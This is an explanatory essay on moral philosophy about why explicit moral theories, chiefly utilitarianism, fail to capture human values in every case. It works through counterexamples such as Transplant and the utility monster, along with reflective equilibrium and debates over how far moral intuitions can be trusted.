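# Why explicit moral theories fail to capture human values in every situation

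## What a moral theory is meant to do

A moral theory is a finite set of principles that should determine which acts are right, or which outcomes are better, in every possible case. Plato, Aquinas, Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill disagreed about what the right act is, but they all assumed that general principles can capture it, as Väyrynen observes in *Moral Particularism* (2011). A smaller group of philosophers, who usually trace their view to Aristotle, doubts that assumption.

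A moral theory can be thought of as a rule with an input and an output. The input is a non-moral description of who is involved, what each person could do, and what would then happen to whom. The output is a verdict, for example that a certain act is wrong. Classical utilitarianism, the theory of Jeremy Bentham and Mill, is the plainest example. On this theory, the right act is whichever of a person's options produces the greatest total happiness.

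The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) gives the example of Malory, who has promised to take Chris grocery shopping. On the way out, Malory gets a call from Sam, whose pipes have burst and who needs help at once. To apply the rule, a utilitarian estimates how much happier or unhappier each of Malory's options would leave everyone it affects, adds up the amounts for each option and compares the totals. If the flood would ruin Sam's flat and the delay would only annoy Chris, Malory should go to Sam. The promise counts only through its effects, such as Chris's disappointment or a loss of trust.

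Most people would probably reach the same verdict without calculating anything. But they would lack an explanation of why it is right and a way to tell how bad Sam's plumbing has to be to justify breaking a promise. Moral theorists try to supply both.

### Standards and guides, absolute and contributory principles

It would be odd for someone facing a moral decision to stop and add up other people's happiness. Philosophers therefore distinguish two jobs that a principle can do. A standard explains why right acts are right, while a guide helps people decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) compares this to investing in the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success consists in, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor choosing shares.

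Most utilitarians follow Mill in treating the happiness principle as a standard of right action. For daily use they recommend ordinary rules like "keep your promises", because they think people who follow such rules usually do more good than people who calculate. Kant wanted his supreme principle, the categorical imperative, to be both a standard and a guide for daily decisions. In one formulation it requires people to act only on maxims they could will as universal law, and Kant thought an ordinary conscientious person could use it to test a plan of action.

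The distinction between a guide and a standard affects what counts as an objection. Nobody can trace all the consequences of an act in the time available for choosing it. That is a serious objection to the happiness principle as a guide, but a utilitarian can accept it and keep the principle as a standard. This reply is open to dispute, because some philosophers think a moral principle has to be usable. R. M. Hare, the twentieth-century Oxford philosopher, held that the purpose of moral principles is to guide action. The same reply does not work when the principle gives a wrong verdict. If it implies that some plainly monstrous act is right, it fails as an explanation of rightness, no matter how little people use it to make decisions.

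Principles also differ in strength. An absolute principle states that every act of a certain kind is wrong (or right) overall. If "do not break promises" is absolute, Malory acted wrongly, however serious the emergency at Sam's flat was. A contributory principle states only that a feature always counts for or against an act, though other features may outweigh it. On that reading, Malory's broken promise counted against going to Sam, but the emergency outweighed it.

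According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, one justified broken promise refutes the absolute principle that promises must be kept, but not the contributory principle that a promise gives some reason to keep it. Refuting the contributory principle requires a promise that gives no reason to keep it, or even a reason to break it. The entry's candidate is a promise not to keep one's next three promises. The case has to be unusual because ordinary conflicts between duties are compatible with contributory principles.

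### Three meanings of "capturing human values"

Whether a theory captures human values depends on what "captures" means. It could mean that the theory predicts the judgments people will actually make, including their prejudices and mistakes. It could mean that the theory's verdicts match people's considered judgments, the ones they still hold after calm reflection. Or it could mean that the theory states what is in fact right, whether or not anybody agrees.

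In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls proposed to start from the judgments of competent people, meaning people of normal intelligence who know the relevant facts, keep an open mind and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. A judgment counted only if the person made it without fear or personal gain, had looked carefully at the facts, felt certain of it, and agreed with what other competent people decide in similar cases. Rawls also excluded judgments reached by consciously applying a moral principle, since using them to test that principle would be circular. The task is then to find a set of principles that yields the same judgments "case by case" when a competent person applies them deliberately.

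Rawls's theory concerns which moral principles people would endorse. He denied that it explained what causes moral judgments. The causes might be emotions, upbringing or an insight into moral facts, and it didn't matter for his purposes which. He was also cautious about concluding that endorsed principles are correct. He presumed only that if reasonable principles for settling moral questions exist, then principles that fit the considered judgments of competent people will at least come close to them.

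A theory can achieve one of these three aims and fail at another. Suppose jurors go easier on defendants they find attractive. Principles that predicted their decisions would have to mention good looks, but few jurors would endorse such a principle once they saw it written down. People can also endorse principles that are false. The calm and settled opinions of a slave-owning society might be consistent with one another and still be wrong. Kant thought the apparent adequacy of a principle was no sure proof that it was correct. Some more recent philosophers explain moral intuitions by evolutionary or social pressures that do not track the truth. If they are right, even a perfect match with those intuitions would be little evidence that a theory is true.

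So an argument about one of these claims need not settle the others. An experiment showing that people's judgments shift with the wording of a question is evidence against a simple predictive theory, but it does not show that utilitarianism is false. Nor would a proof that utilitarianism is true show that anyone's judgments follow it. A counterexample is a real or imagined case in which what a theory implies conflicts with a considered judgment. It bears directly on endorsement, but it bears on truth only if considered judgments are evidence of what is right, which most moral philosophers assume and some deny.

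### Four ways to fail

A deliberately bad theory is useful here. Suppose its only principle is "it is wrong to break a promise", read as absolute.

If Sam calls because of a heart attack rather than the pipes, the theory still forbids Malory to break the promise to Chris, a verdict almost everyone would, on reflection, consider wrong. The theory gives no verdict on whether Malory may punch a stranger to whom nobody has promised anything. If Malory has carelessly promised the same afternoon to two people, the theory gives conflicting verdicts, because whatever Malory does will break a promise and so be wrong.

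An obvious repair is to amend the principle to "keep your promises unless something more important is at stake". This allows Malory to rush to Sam's bedside and also resolves the double booking. But the theory does not specify what is more important than what, so whoever applies it must use their own moral judgment to settle the question the theory was supposed to answer.

This last failure is easy to exaggerate, since applying any rule takes some judgment. Väyrynen borrows an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who asks whether a war memorial in the form of a Jeep breaks a rule against vehicles in the park. The park still has a rule even if the answer is unclear. The amended promise principle has a more serious problem, because it leaves almost all of the moral judgment to the person applying it. Some philosophers deny that this is a failure. They think an honest theory lists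 the considerations that matter and leaves a person of good judgment to weigh them. Rawls, however, in *A Theory of Justice*, called a conception of justice with no account of how to weigh its principles "half a conception".

Theorists have long tried to rule out gaps and conflicts in advance. Mill required either one fundamental principle or a fixed order of precedence among several. In *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, Sayre-McCord (1985) states this aim as three conditions. The principles must never give conflicting directives, lines of justification must connect each principle to the others, and the theory must answer every moral question it recognises as legitimate. Utilitarianism easily meets all three, because a single principle answers every question and justifies every lesser rule. This explains much of its appeal, and also why its critics put so much effort into finding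 cases where it gives the wrong verdict.

A theory can meet the three conditions and still face that criticism. The conditions concern only how a theory's principles relate to one another, and Sayre-McCord points out that a theory could satisfy them all without producing one moral evaluation that anybody finds attractive. For instance, the principle "Maximise the number of red objects" would yield a verdict in nearly every case.

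### Generalists and particularists

Doubts about moral theory are old. Aristotle warned against seeking more exactness in ethics than its subject allows, and held that moral generalisations are true only "for the most part", though scholars dispute how far he would have agreed with his modern admirers. In 1929 A. C. Ewing argued that morality was not a matter of principle, because the only two plausible ways to reduce it to principles, one based on consequences and the other on duties, were both indefensible. A year later W. D. Ross argued more moderately that several basic duties always count, but that no formula settles what to do when they conflict. In 1979 John McDowell argued that a good person knows what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way rather than by applying universal principles. Jonathan Dancy took the doubt furthest, arguing in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and again in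 2004 that even the features Ross relied on can change their moral force from one case to another.

Generalism is the view that morality, or moral thought, depends on principles. Particularism denies this, but allows that some principles may be true or useful. Some particularists do claim that there are no true moral principles, but Dancy's later position is that moral thought and judgment would be possible without a suitable supply of them. A generalist therefore cannot settle the dispute by producing one or two principles that have no exceptions. Refuting utilitarianism does not settle it either, because another theory may survive.

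A narrower question is whether morality is codifiable, meaning that a finite set of principles could give the correct verdicts without further moral judgment. The idea that it is codifiable was the main target of the philosophers who revived virtue ethics, an approach centred on good character, in the twentieth century. Peped's *Is it impossible to apply the virtues?* describes them as attacking the hope for a code that would determine the right act in any particular case and that even a person without virtue could understand and apply correctly. Someone can give up that hope and remain a generalist of sorts. Ross, for example, thought that principles identify what counts in a case but do not determine the overall verdict. Another intermediate view is that each moral truth is explained by some principle, but no finite set of principles explains them all.

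One quick argument that morality must be codifiable starts from supervenience, the claim that two cases cannot differ morally without also differing in some non-moral respect. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts this claim, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* lists a version of the argument among the popular ones against particularism. If it was right for Malory to go to Sam, then it would be right in any case with exactly the same non-moral details. So if we joined a complete description of Malory's world to complete descriptions of every other possible world in which someone acts rightly, with "or" between them, we would have a true and exceptionless statement of when acts are right.

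A statement that lists right acts by their full descriptions is also useless as a theory, and the two sides largely agree that it does not count as a principle. The descriptions would be full of facts that have nothing to do with rightness, such as whether the act took place east of Hollywood, and they might be too long for any human to think. Above all, the statement would not explain why any of the acts is right. Supervenience guarantees that moral verdicts depend in some way on the non-moral facts, but not that anyone could write that dependence down in a form short enough to understand.

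## How a counterexample works, and when it refutes a theory

A moral theory is meant to hold in every possible case, so a single wrong verdict makes it false. This is why so much moral philosophy consists of thinking about cases. Kagan observes in *Thinking about Cases* (2001) that philosophers get a feel for a theory by checking what it implies in a range of cases, and that they believe they have shown something significant when they find a convincing counterexample.

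### Transplant, step by step

The critic first states the principle, here the utilitarian principle of the greatest total happiness, and then describes a case in enough detail to determine how the principle applies. *Objections to Utilitarianism* uses the example of Transplant, in which five patients will soon die unless they receive new organs: a heart, a liver, lungs and two kidneys. A healthy patient who has come in for a check-up could supply all of them. The surgeon can kill this patient and save the five, or let the five die. Philippa Foot sketched the case in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave it its familiar form.

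A utilitarian could still say that the killing is wrong, because if news of it got out, people would be afraid to go to hospital, and the harm might exceed the good of four extra lives. So the critic adds that nobody will ever find out, that all the operations will succeed, and that anyone who survives will live equally long and happily. *Counterintuitive intuitions*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, points to an alternative that saves as many lives, violates nobody's rights and takes one fewer transplant, presumably by using the organs of one of the five, who would die anyway, to save the other four. The critic can rule this out too, by adding that none of the five is a match for any other. But each addition makes the case less like anything readers have experienced.

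The critic can now derive what utilitarianism implies. Suppose each survivor will enjoy an amount of happiness *h*. If the surgeon kills the healthy patient, the total is 5*h*, and otherwise it is *h*. Grief probably widens the gap, because five families will mourn if the patient is spared and only one if the patient is killed. Killing the patient therefore produces the most happiness. Since utilitarianism counts only the best option as right, it implies that killing the patient is right and sparing the patient is wrong.

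But almost everyone judges that the surgeon must not do it, and still thinks so after reflection. The critic concludes that utilitarianism is false.

A case like this works only against a particular belief. *In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2025) describes the target of Transplant as the belief that it is permissible to kill one person to save five. The case doesn't challenge someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill the innocent. Challenging an absolute prohibition takes a different kind of case, such as Ticking Time Bomb, in which torturing someone is the only way to save many innocent lives. Most readers judge that torture would be permissible there, which conflicts with the belief that torture is wrong in every possible case. Their judgment is still consistent with the contributory version of that belief, which holds that torture always counts against an act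 but can be outweighed.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

The argument from Transplant involves three claims:

- **Principle:** the right act is the one that produces the most happiness.
- **Case:** in Transplant, killing the healthy patient produces the most happiness.
- **Judgment:** killing the healthy patient is not right.

The principle, the description of the case, and the judgment about the case can't all be true, but logic alone doesn't show which to reject. The critic accepts the case and the judgment, and infers that the principle is false. A utilitarian can accept the principle and the case, and infer just as validly that the judgment is false. Someone who is sure of both the principle and the judgment should conclude that the case cannot be as the critic describes it.

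Mizrahi, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, explains the point with an episode from astronomy. Copernicus's opponents reasoned that if the Earth went round the sun, the stars would appear to shift over the course of a year. Nobody could see such a shift, so they concluded that Copernicus was wrong. They had wrongly assumed that the stars were close enough for the naked eye to detect it. Mizrahi thinks that philosophers who use counterexamples make a similar hidden assumption, that judging hypothetical cases by intuition is a good way to find out the truth about a subject. If T is the theory and A is this assumption, a counterexample establishes only "not-T or not-A". To conclude "not-T", the critic needs independent grounds for A, just as Galileo had to satisfy his contemporaries that the telescope was trustworthy before he could use it against Ptolemy.

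Mizrahi puts the assumption that intuitions are reliable in a slightly odd place. Utilitarianism implies its verdict on Transplant whether or not they are reliable. The critic needs the assumption to support the claim that the verdict is wrong. The main point still holds, because a critic can't use that claim to refute the principle without being able to defend it.

Some philosophers would answer that intuition is the best evidence anyone has about such questions. Mizrahi replies that the best method available may still be a poor one. That's true, and it counts against the claim that counterexamples are conclusive, but it gives no reason to ignore them. Mizrahi does not deny that intuitions carry some weight.

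A defender of utilitarianism has four options. One is to give it up. Another is to revise it, for example to "produce the most happiness you can without killing anyone who has not consented". The revised theory matches the ordinary verdict on Transplant, but it also forbids killing one person without their consent to save a million. Its defender also has to explain why consent has this special role when happiness was supposed to be all that mattered.

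The defender can also deny that the principle implies the verdict. Real surgeons can't be sure of keeping such a secret, and a utilitarian can point to the damage that exposure would do. This is a good reply to a carelessly described case, but a critic can usually repair the description. Defenders who reply this way may also be tempted to believe whatever facts would save their theory. A writer at the economics site Econlib complains that utilitarians often do this, and that it makes their social science worse. The remaining option is to accept the verdict and reject the judgment, which philosophers call biting the bullet. On this view, the surgeon ought to kill the patient, and almost everyone is mistaken about the case.

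### Reflective equilibrium

Most moral philosophers choose among these options by some version of reflective equilibrium. The idea comes from Nelson Goodman, who in the 1950s asked how anyone could justify the rules of logic. He answered that we amend a rule if it allows an inference we are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. Rawls applied this idea to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In *Can We Trust Our Intuitions?*, Voorhoeve describes the procedure as working back and forth between judgments about cases and the principles thought to govern them, and revising either where necessary. A person reaches equilibrium when their judgments and principles are consistent and some of them support or explain others.

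The method allows someone who finds utilitarianism attractive to respond to Transplant in either of two ways. They might decide that they are more certain the surgeon would be wrong to kill than they are of the theory, and look for a principle that limits what people may do to one another. Or they might reflect on the five who will die, ask why their bad luck should count for so little, and change their mind about the surgeon.

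Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium in the late 1970s, distinguished a narrow version from a wide one. In the narrow version, people adjust only their principles and judgments to fit each other. In the wide version, they also consider background theories, such as those about what persons are, what morality does in a society and where moral judgments come from. Evidence that the judgment behind a counterexample comes from prejudice can then count against that judgment, even if the person feels very sure of it.

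Beliefs in equilibrium can still be false, like those of the slave-owning society. The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that if evolution distorted the judgments people started with, they can only correct distorted judgments with other distorted judgments. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, replies with an example. Six people see a getaway car, and a detective interviews them separately. Two of them report the same number plate, and the other four report four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be confident about the plate that two of them reported, because the chance that any two of the six would pick the same wrong number at random is about one in 145 million. Huemer argues that, similarly, a large body of moral intuitions that fit together could be roughly right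 even if most intuitions were wrong.

The example depends on the witnesses not having talked to each other. People in the same society have similar upbringings, and all humans share an evolutionary history, so agreement among their moral intuitions is weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. Huemer's argument shows that unreliable intuitions can still be useful, but it doesn't show which ones to trust when a theory and a judgment conflict.

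### When the judgment should give way

In this debate, an intuition is how something strikes a person before any reasoning. A person can have an intuition without believing it, just as someone who knows about refraction can see a stick in water as bent without believing that it is. An intuition about Transplant becomes a considered judgment only if the person still accepts it after reflection, and reflecting on a good enough theory might lead them to reject it.

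*What Good are Counterexamples?* (Weatherson 2003) argues that a theory can sometimes be good enough to keep despite a counterexample. Its main example comes from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers once thought that to know something is to have a justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck, like someone who reads the correct time off a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. It seems that this person doesn't know the time, and nearly all epistemologists abandoned the theory. Weatherson thinks they may have been too quick. He points out that moral philosophers rarely treat a counterintuitive verdict as immediately refuting utilitarianism, and he thinks their practice is usually better.

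He proposes four criteria for judging a theory. It should agree with most intuitions about cases, especially the strong ones. It should not have unacceptable general consequences, such as making the right decision depend on how someone describes the options. It should use theoretically important concepts, and it should be simple. People once classified whales as fish because whales live in the sea. They later adopted a classification that groups animals by more important similarities, and nobody now thinks the old intuition refutes it. A theory may also explain why people have the intuitions it rejects, which makes those intuitions count less against it.

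Weatherson holds that a theory which contradicted almost all intuitions would be false for that reason, however simple it was. Otherwise, what matters is how the theory compares with its rivals. He suggests that it would be good news for utilitarianism if no plausible rival were reasonably systematic. But simplicity is easier to defend as a guide in some subjects than in others. If morality consists of several independent duties, as W. D. Ross believed, a preference for simple theories would lead people away from the truth.

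Kagan asks why judgments about cases deserve trust. People trust their eyes partly because they can fit most of what they see into a good overall theory of the physical world, which also explains exceptions such as a straight stick that looks bent in water. Kagan thinks that nobody has yet done this for moral intuitions. Kagan also notes that moral disagreement may be more symmetrical than disagreement with a colour-blind person, who simply misses the difference between red and green, because each side may claim to see features that the other misses.

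Weatherson attributes to Ernest Sosa the reply that this standard is too high, because nobody can check perception as a whole against anything else. Weatherson thinks the reply only partly works, because we can at least check sight against touch, and it is hard to see how to divide intuitions into kinds that we could check against each other in the same way.

Peter Singer, a utilitarian, argues that some intuitions come from sources unrelated to the truth. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to keep their own clothes dry, but few think it seriously wrong to keep money that would save a starving child on another continent. Singer suggests that physical distance influences these reactions, and he thinks distance has no moral importance.

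As Kahane describes it, research by the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues appears to show that most people who follow their immediate intuitions reach deontological verdicts, while those who deliberate reach utilitarian ones. (A deontological theory forbids some acts even when they would have the best results.) Singer and Greene have both suggested that humans evolved a strong aversion to close-range violence because our ancestors lived in small groups where people could harm each other only at close range. If that's why people recoil from the surgeon in Transplant, their reaction is a product of human history and not much evidence against utilitarianism.

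The conclusion depends on both the psychology and the claim that closeness is morally irrelevant, and Huemer points out that Singer relies on intuition for that claim. A sceptic could use the same conflict between intuitions to argue that no intuitions are reliable, including utilitarian ones. Deliberation also does not always favour utilitarianism. Kant argued that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who is looking for his victim, and hardly anyone reaches that view by gut reaction.

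Huemer proposes discounting the intuitions that are most open to bias and building on the rest. He would give less weight to an intuition if it is peculiar to one culture, if it favours behaviour that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce, or if it favours the person who has it. Evidence of such bias undercuts an intuition without showing that it is false. Someone who learns that evolution produced their disgust at incest loses a reason to think incest wrong, but the discovery is not a reason to think it permissible.

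Huemer is more suspicious of judgments about particular cases than of some abstract principles, because cases arouse stronger emotions and cultures have clearer rules about them. But people also tend to accept generalisations after thinking only of typical examples. For instance, it sounds obvious that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. This is false if two assassins fire at the same man and the first bullet kills him, but the other would have killed him if the first had not.

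Huemer trusts formal principles most. These don't evaluate any act by themselves but limit how evaluations can fit together. One example is "if it is wrong to do A, and wrong to do B, then it is wrong to do both". He uses it to raise a problem for even a weak deontological theory, on which it is sometimes wrong to harm one person to give another a slightly greater benefit. Suppose two acts would have these effects:

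| Act | Effect on the first person | Effect on the second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 |
| B | +2 | −1 |
| Both | +1 | +1 |

If both harms are of the forbidden kind, A and B are each wrong. The formal principle then implies that doing both is wrong, although doing both leaves each person better off. Huemer admits that a deontologist might reject the formal principle, accept that doing both is wrong, or define the forbidden kind of harm so that the situation cannot arise. He uses the example to illustrate how theory could overturn common sense, and leaves open whether it does so here.

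It is not clear what his tests imply about Transplant. The judgment that the surgeon must not kill arouses strong emotion, and an aversion to killing members of one's own group may well have an evolutionary explanation. But the judgment is widely shared, and it doesn't favour the person making it. Someone who doesn't know which of the six patients they will be has a five in six chance of needing an organ, so they are more likely to survive if the surgeon kills. A utilitarian who wants to dismiss the judgment as bias therefore has more to prove than Singer does in the case of the distant child.

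### Huemer's case against utilitarianism and Chappell's reply

Huemer rejects utilitarianism, although he thinks intuitionism could support a radical revision of common sense. In a passage quoted in *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, he argues that utilitarians who reject intuition as a source of justified belief have no reason to think that enjoyment is better than suffering, or that anyone should care about other people. If they accept it, he says, they should also accept, at least provisionally, the intuitions behind the counterexamples. There are so many counterexamples, and the intuitions are so strong and widespread, that he finds it hard to see how utilitarianism could be justified overall.

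Chappell (2022), in *Utilitarianism and Reflective Equilibrium*, accepts that intuitions count but thinks they favour something close to utilitarianism. His first reply is that people who condemn the surgeon may be reacting to recklessness. Killing a patient for organs would normally be disastrous, and a real surgeon would almost never be justified in expecting a good outcome this time, so a utilitarian can condemn such a person. Chappell then imagines that the surgeon has perfectly reliable testimony, as if from God, that the killing will save the most lives and have no bad side effects. When he thinks carefully about this case and pictures the five who would otherwise die, he has no trouble endorsing the act.

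The blog post *A Bayesian Analysis Of When Utilitarianism Diverges From Our Intuitions* supports him by arguing more generally that if utilitarianism is true, we should expect it to clash with intuition in just those cases where intuition is likely to go wrong. People who think about Transplant, for example, may confuse the doctor's character with the rightness of the act. That would be useful evidence if we could show independently that the confusion occurs. Otherwise, a defender of almost any theory could explain away its counterexamples in the same way.

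Chappell grants that some people will still judge the act wrong when they are certain of its results. He thinks they should ask whether deontology has even more counterintuitive implications. It seems to protect the one healthy patient at the expense of the five only because organ failure happened to strike them rather than him. It also implies that a bystander should often hope that someone acts wrongly, since the wrong act would have the best outcome. Chappell finds it incredible that keeping a deathbed promise could matter more than the lives of many innocent people. He thinks intuitions about what matters should carry more weight in choosing a theory than verdicts about which acts to call "wrong".

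A commenter asked why a deontologist couldn't simply call Chappell's own claims incredible. Chappell answered that deontologists usually talk about right and wrong, and that their claims sound less plausible when restated as claims about what is important. He also conceded that no argument will persuade someone who isn't bothered by any of this. But a deontologist need not accept the restatement. They can think that five deaths are worse than one and that the surgeon still has no right to prevent them by murder. Chappell's argument is strongest against people who already believe that rightness must follow from what matters most, which is a large part of what deontologists deny.

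In a passage quoted at Econlib, Huemer says that utilitarianism is "not a crazy view" and that he is growing more sympathetic to it over time.

### Objections to invented cases

Some philosophers doubt that made-up stories like Transplant are a good way to study ethics. In *Three Shortcomings of the Trolley Method of Moral Philosophy*, Crain (2023) makes three complaints about them. The stories are about life and death, whereas most moral decisions are about smaller things. They include almost no detail about the person who has to choose, so readers tend to imagine someone from a rich Western society. And they misrepresent moral decisions, which usually involve habit and uncertainty and seldom come with a short list of options. In *Off the Rails*, Heywood and Reed (2023) describe related criticisms from anthropologists and discuss the "thinness" of philosophers' thought experiments.

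Stoner and Swartwood reply that a counterexample tests a belief and does not have to resemble the decisions in which people use that belief. They compare it to a clinical trial of a cancer drug, which looks nothing like a conversation between a doctor and a patient but produces a result the doctor can use. For the same reason, it would be an abuse of Ticking Time Bomb to conclude that governments should be allowed to torture. The case shows that few people think torture is wrong in every possible situation, but real governments are never in the situation it describes.

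They also argue that extreme cases can help with ordinary decisions. Peter Unger describes a man called Bob who has put his retirement savings into an expensive car. Bob can save a child from a train only by diverting it onto a track where it will destroy the car, and he lets the child die. Nearly everyone thinks this is monstrous. Few people will face Bob's choice, but many believe that morality never requires large sacrifices for strangers, and that belief affects how much they give to charity.

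Stoner and Swartwood rewrite Transplant to fill in the missing details. The surgeon is now named Sara, and she is 37, divorced, in debt and on uneasy terms with her parents. None of this affects whether she may murder a patient, and the result reads like a parody. But they concede that missing details can matter. When students in their classes read one another's cases, the readers sometimes add details from their own experience that reverse the judgment the writer expected. Stoner and Swartwood treat this as a fault in those particular cases. How many famous cases have this fault is partly an empirical question, which their classroom experience cannot settle.

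Dowding (2022), in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory*, uses two terms from social science to sort out these complaints. An experiment has internal validity if the factor the researchers varied caused the result. It has external validity if the result also holds outside the laboratory. Suppose subjects read a speech by an imaginary candidate and see a photograph, and researchers change only the candidate's hair colour. If hair colour affects how people say they would vote, the experiment may be internally valid. But hair colour might have no effect in a real election, where voters know much more about the candidates.

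An imaginary case lacks internal validity if people's judgments respond to something other than what its author intended. Chappell objects to Transplant on these grounds, suggesting that readers are really condemning recklessness. Dowding thinks the danger grows as cases become more fantastic, because authors leave more unspecified and readers can't tell which details affect their reactions. Disagreement is also a problem. Even in the best-known trolley case, where a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, about a fifth of Greene's subjects did not approve of diverting it.

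External validity matters when someone applies a verdict about an imaginary case to a real one. Crain's complaint that moral life is nothing like a trolley problem is a serious objection to that use. It is a much weaker objection to a counterexample, because utilitarianism is supposed to be true of imaginary surgeons as well as real ones. If its verdict on Transplant is wrong, utilitarianism is false, even if no hospital ever faces the choice. Only a philosopher who defended utilitarianism as a guide to making decisions, and not as a standard of what is right, could dismiss the case.

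Dowding concludes that whether one case can be decisive depends on the nature of moral theory. If moral truths resemble mathematical theorems, a case like Transplant could refute utilitarianism outright. If they are more like scientific claims, he thinks no single case will refute it, though Transplant still gives a strong reason to doubt it. But even a scientific claim about all swans is false if one swan is black. Further sightings make scientists more confident that they did not misidentify the first bird. A critic of utilitarianism can gain similar confidence from further counterexamples, provided that they differ enough from Transplant that the same bias is unlikely to explain them all.

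## The main theories and the verdicts that count against them

Critics of utilitarianism have several more cases, which count against different parts of the theory. Woodard (2019), in *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*, defines utilitarianism by three claims: consequentialism, that the goodness of outcomes explains which acts are right; welfarism, that only well-being is good in itself; and sum-ranking, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being in it. The classical version adds that well-being consists of happiness. Someone can reject one of these claims and keep the others, so it matters which claim a case counts against.

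### Utilitarianism

In 1957 the philosopher H. J. McCloskey described a sheriff in a town where a rape has stirred up racial hatred. Most people blame a certain Black man, but the sheriff knows the man is innocent. Framing him will calm the town, but if the sheriff keeps looking for the real culprit, white residents will riot and people will die. Suppose the riot would kill ten people, the court would hang the framed man, and nobody would ever discover the fraud. Framing him would then mean nine fewer deaths, so utilitarianism implies that the sheriff ought to do it.

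The arithmetic resembles that of Transplant, but people probably object for a different reason. The sheriff never touches the victim, so an evolved aversion to close-range violence can hardly explain the objection. People object because the man has done nothing to deserve punishment. *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment* (McCloskey, 1965) argues that the greatest happiness is relevant to choosing a punishment, but that which punishment is just is a separate and more basic question.

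Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, answered that such examples are often fanciful and therefore lose much of their force. He added that utilitarianism could not claim to criticise ordinary moral opinion if it never clashed with it. That is true of any theory worth having, but it shows only that some clashes are tolerable, and a utilitarian still has to explain why the clashes in these examples are.

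Utilitarians usually favour sharing, since a loaf of bread does more for a hungry person than for a full one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) attacked adding up well-being by imagining a utility monster, a being that gets far more out of resources than anyone else, so that the highest total would come from favouring the monster over sharing. Adding up well-being also leads to the repugnant conclusion, a notorious problem about population size.

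Suppose ten individuals have 100 loaves between them, and one of the ten is a monster. Each loaf gives an ordinary person 2 units of happiness and the monster 10, however much the monster has already eaten.

- Equal shares produce 9 × 10 × 2 = 180 units for the ordinary people and 10 × 10 = 100 for the monster, a total of 280.
- Giving the monster everything produces 100 × 10 = 1,000 units. If starvation costs each of the other nine a further 50 units, the total is 1,000 − 450 = 550.

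Since 550 is more than 280, utilitarianism implies that the nine should starve.

Derek Parfit replied that a monster big enough to outweigh everybody alive would need a quality of life millions of times higher than anyone we know, and he doubted that we can imagine such a life. The monster in the small example is less extreme, but it still gets fifty times the happiness that an ordinary person gets from an equal share. *Negative Utility Monsters* suggests that well-being may have an upper limit, so that benefits to one individual who starts from a neutral level could never outweigh great harms to very many others. A utilitarian who makes this argument needs an independent reason to believe in the limit. The limit also would not cover a being that starts out in agony, because relieving that agony could be worth an enormous amount.

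*Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues that Nozick's objection to utilitarianism doesn't depend on whether his utility monster could exist. His objection is that utilitarianism treats the wrong kind of fact as a decisive reason to give up everything one has. Similarly, a theory that permits anyone who sees a square circle to torture a child for a little pleasure is plainly false, even though nobody will ever see a square circle.

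The article admits that this would be a problem for every general theory, because critics could also invent "deontology monsters", creatures that are morally obliged to lie and violate rights. But Nozick describes his monster without using moral terms, and the verdict follows from the theory, whereas a critic who stipulates that some creature ought to lie has assumed the conclusion.

In Nozick's other famous case, neuroscientists have built a machine that can give people any experiences they like. Someone floating in its tank would have the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend, and would believe it was real. If the machine gave everyone a happier life than they have now, classical utilitarianism would imply that everyone should plug in. It would even imply that someone should connect the people who refuse, provided this made them happier and left nobody else worse off. Most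 readers would not plug in, and Nozick concluded that people want to do things and be a certain kind of person, as well as to have the experience of it.

A hedonist might reply that people are just attached to the lives they already lead. Most utilitarians who find the case persuasive instead give up the claim that well-being is happiness and say that it consists in getting what one wants, or in a list of goods that includes friendship and knowledge. This change is compatible with Woodard's three claims, but it makes well-being harder to add up. Utilitarians who appeal to desires have to decide whether a sadist's desires count, while those who appeal to a list have to decide how much friendship is worth a given amount of knowledge, and no one has produced a convincing way to compare such goods.

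Bernard Williams's 1973 case of Jim is unusual among the cases against utilitarianism because the theory's verdict may be correct. As Beck describes it in *Morals, Metaphysics and The Method of Cases*, if Jim shoots one captive villager, nineteen others will go free, and if he refuses, their captor will kill all twenty. Utilitarianism implies that Jim should shoot, and that this is obvious. Williams thought that shooting might well be right, but that it was certainly not obvious.

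*The Right to Lie* (Korsgaard, 1986) explains Bernard Williams's worry about utilitarianism. Any act, however savage, could lead to a better outcome than the alternatives, so a person committed to the best outcome can never say "I am not that sort of person". A utilitarian also has to think it irrational for Jim, who shoots one captive to save the others in Williams's example, to regret shooting, since he did the right thing. This is an objection to the utilitarian explanation of the act, so someone who thinks that a moral theory only has to sort acts into right and wrong can ignore it.

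Hare gave the best-known utilitarian reply to all these cases in *Moral Thinking* (1981), where he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles learned in childhood, such as "don't punish the innocent", and feel guilty if they break them. At the critical level, they choose those principles, and settle conflicts between them, by working out what would best satisfy everyone's preferences. A being with perfect knowledge and no bias, whom Hare called the archangel, could think critically all the time. Human beings have little time and poor information, and they easily persuade themselves that what suits them is for the best. Hare therefore argued that people who think critically would choose to acquire firm principles and rarely question them.

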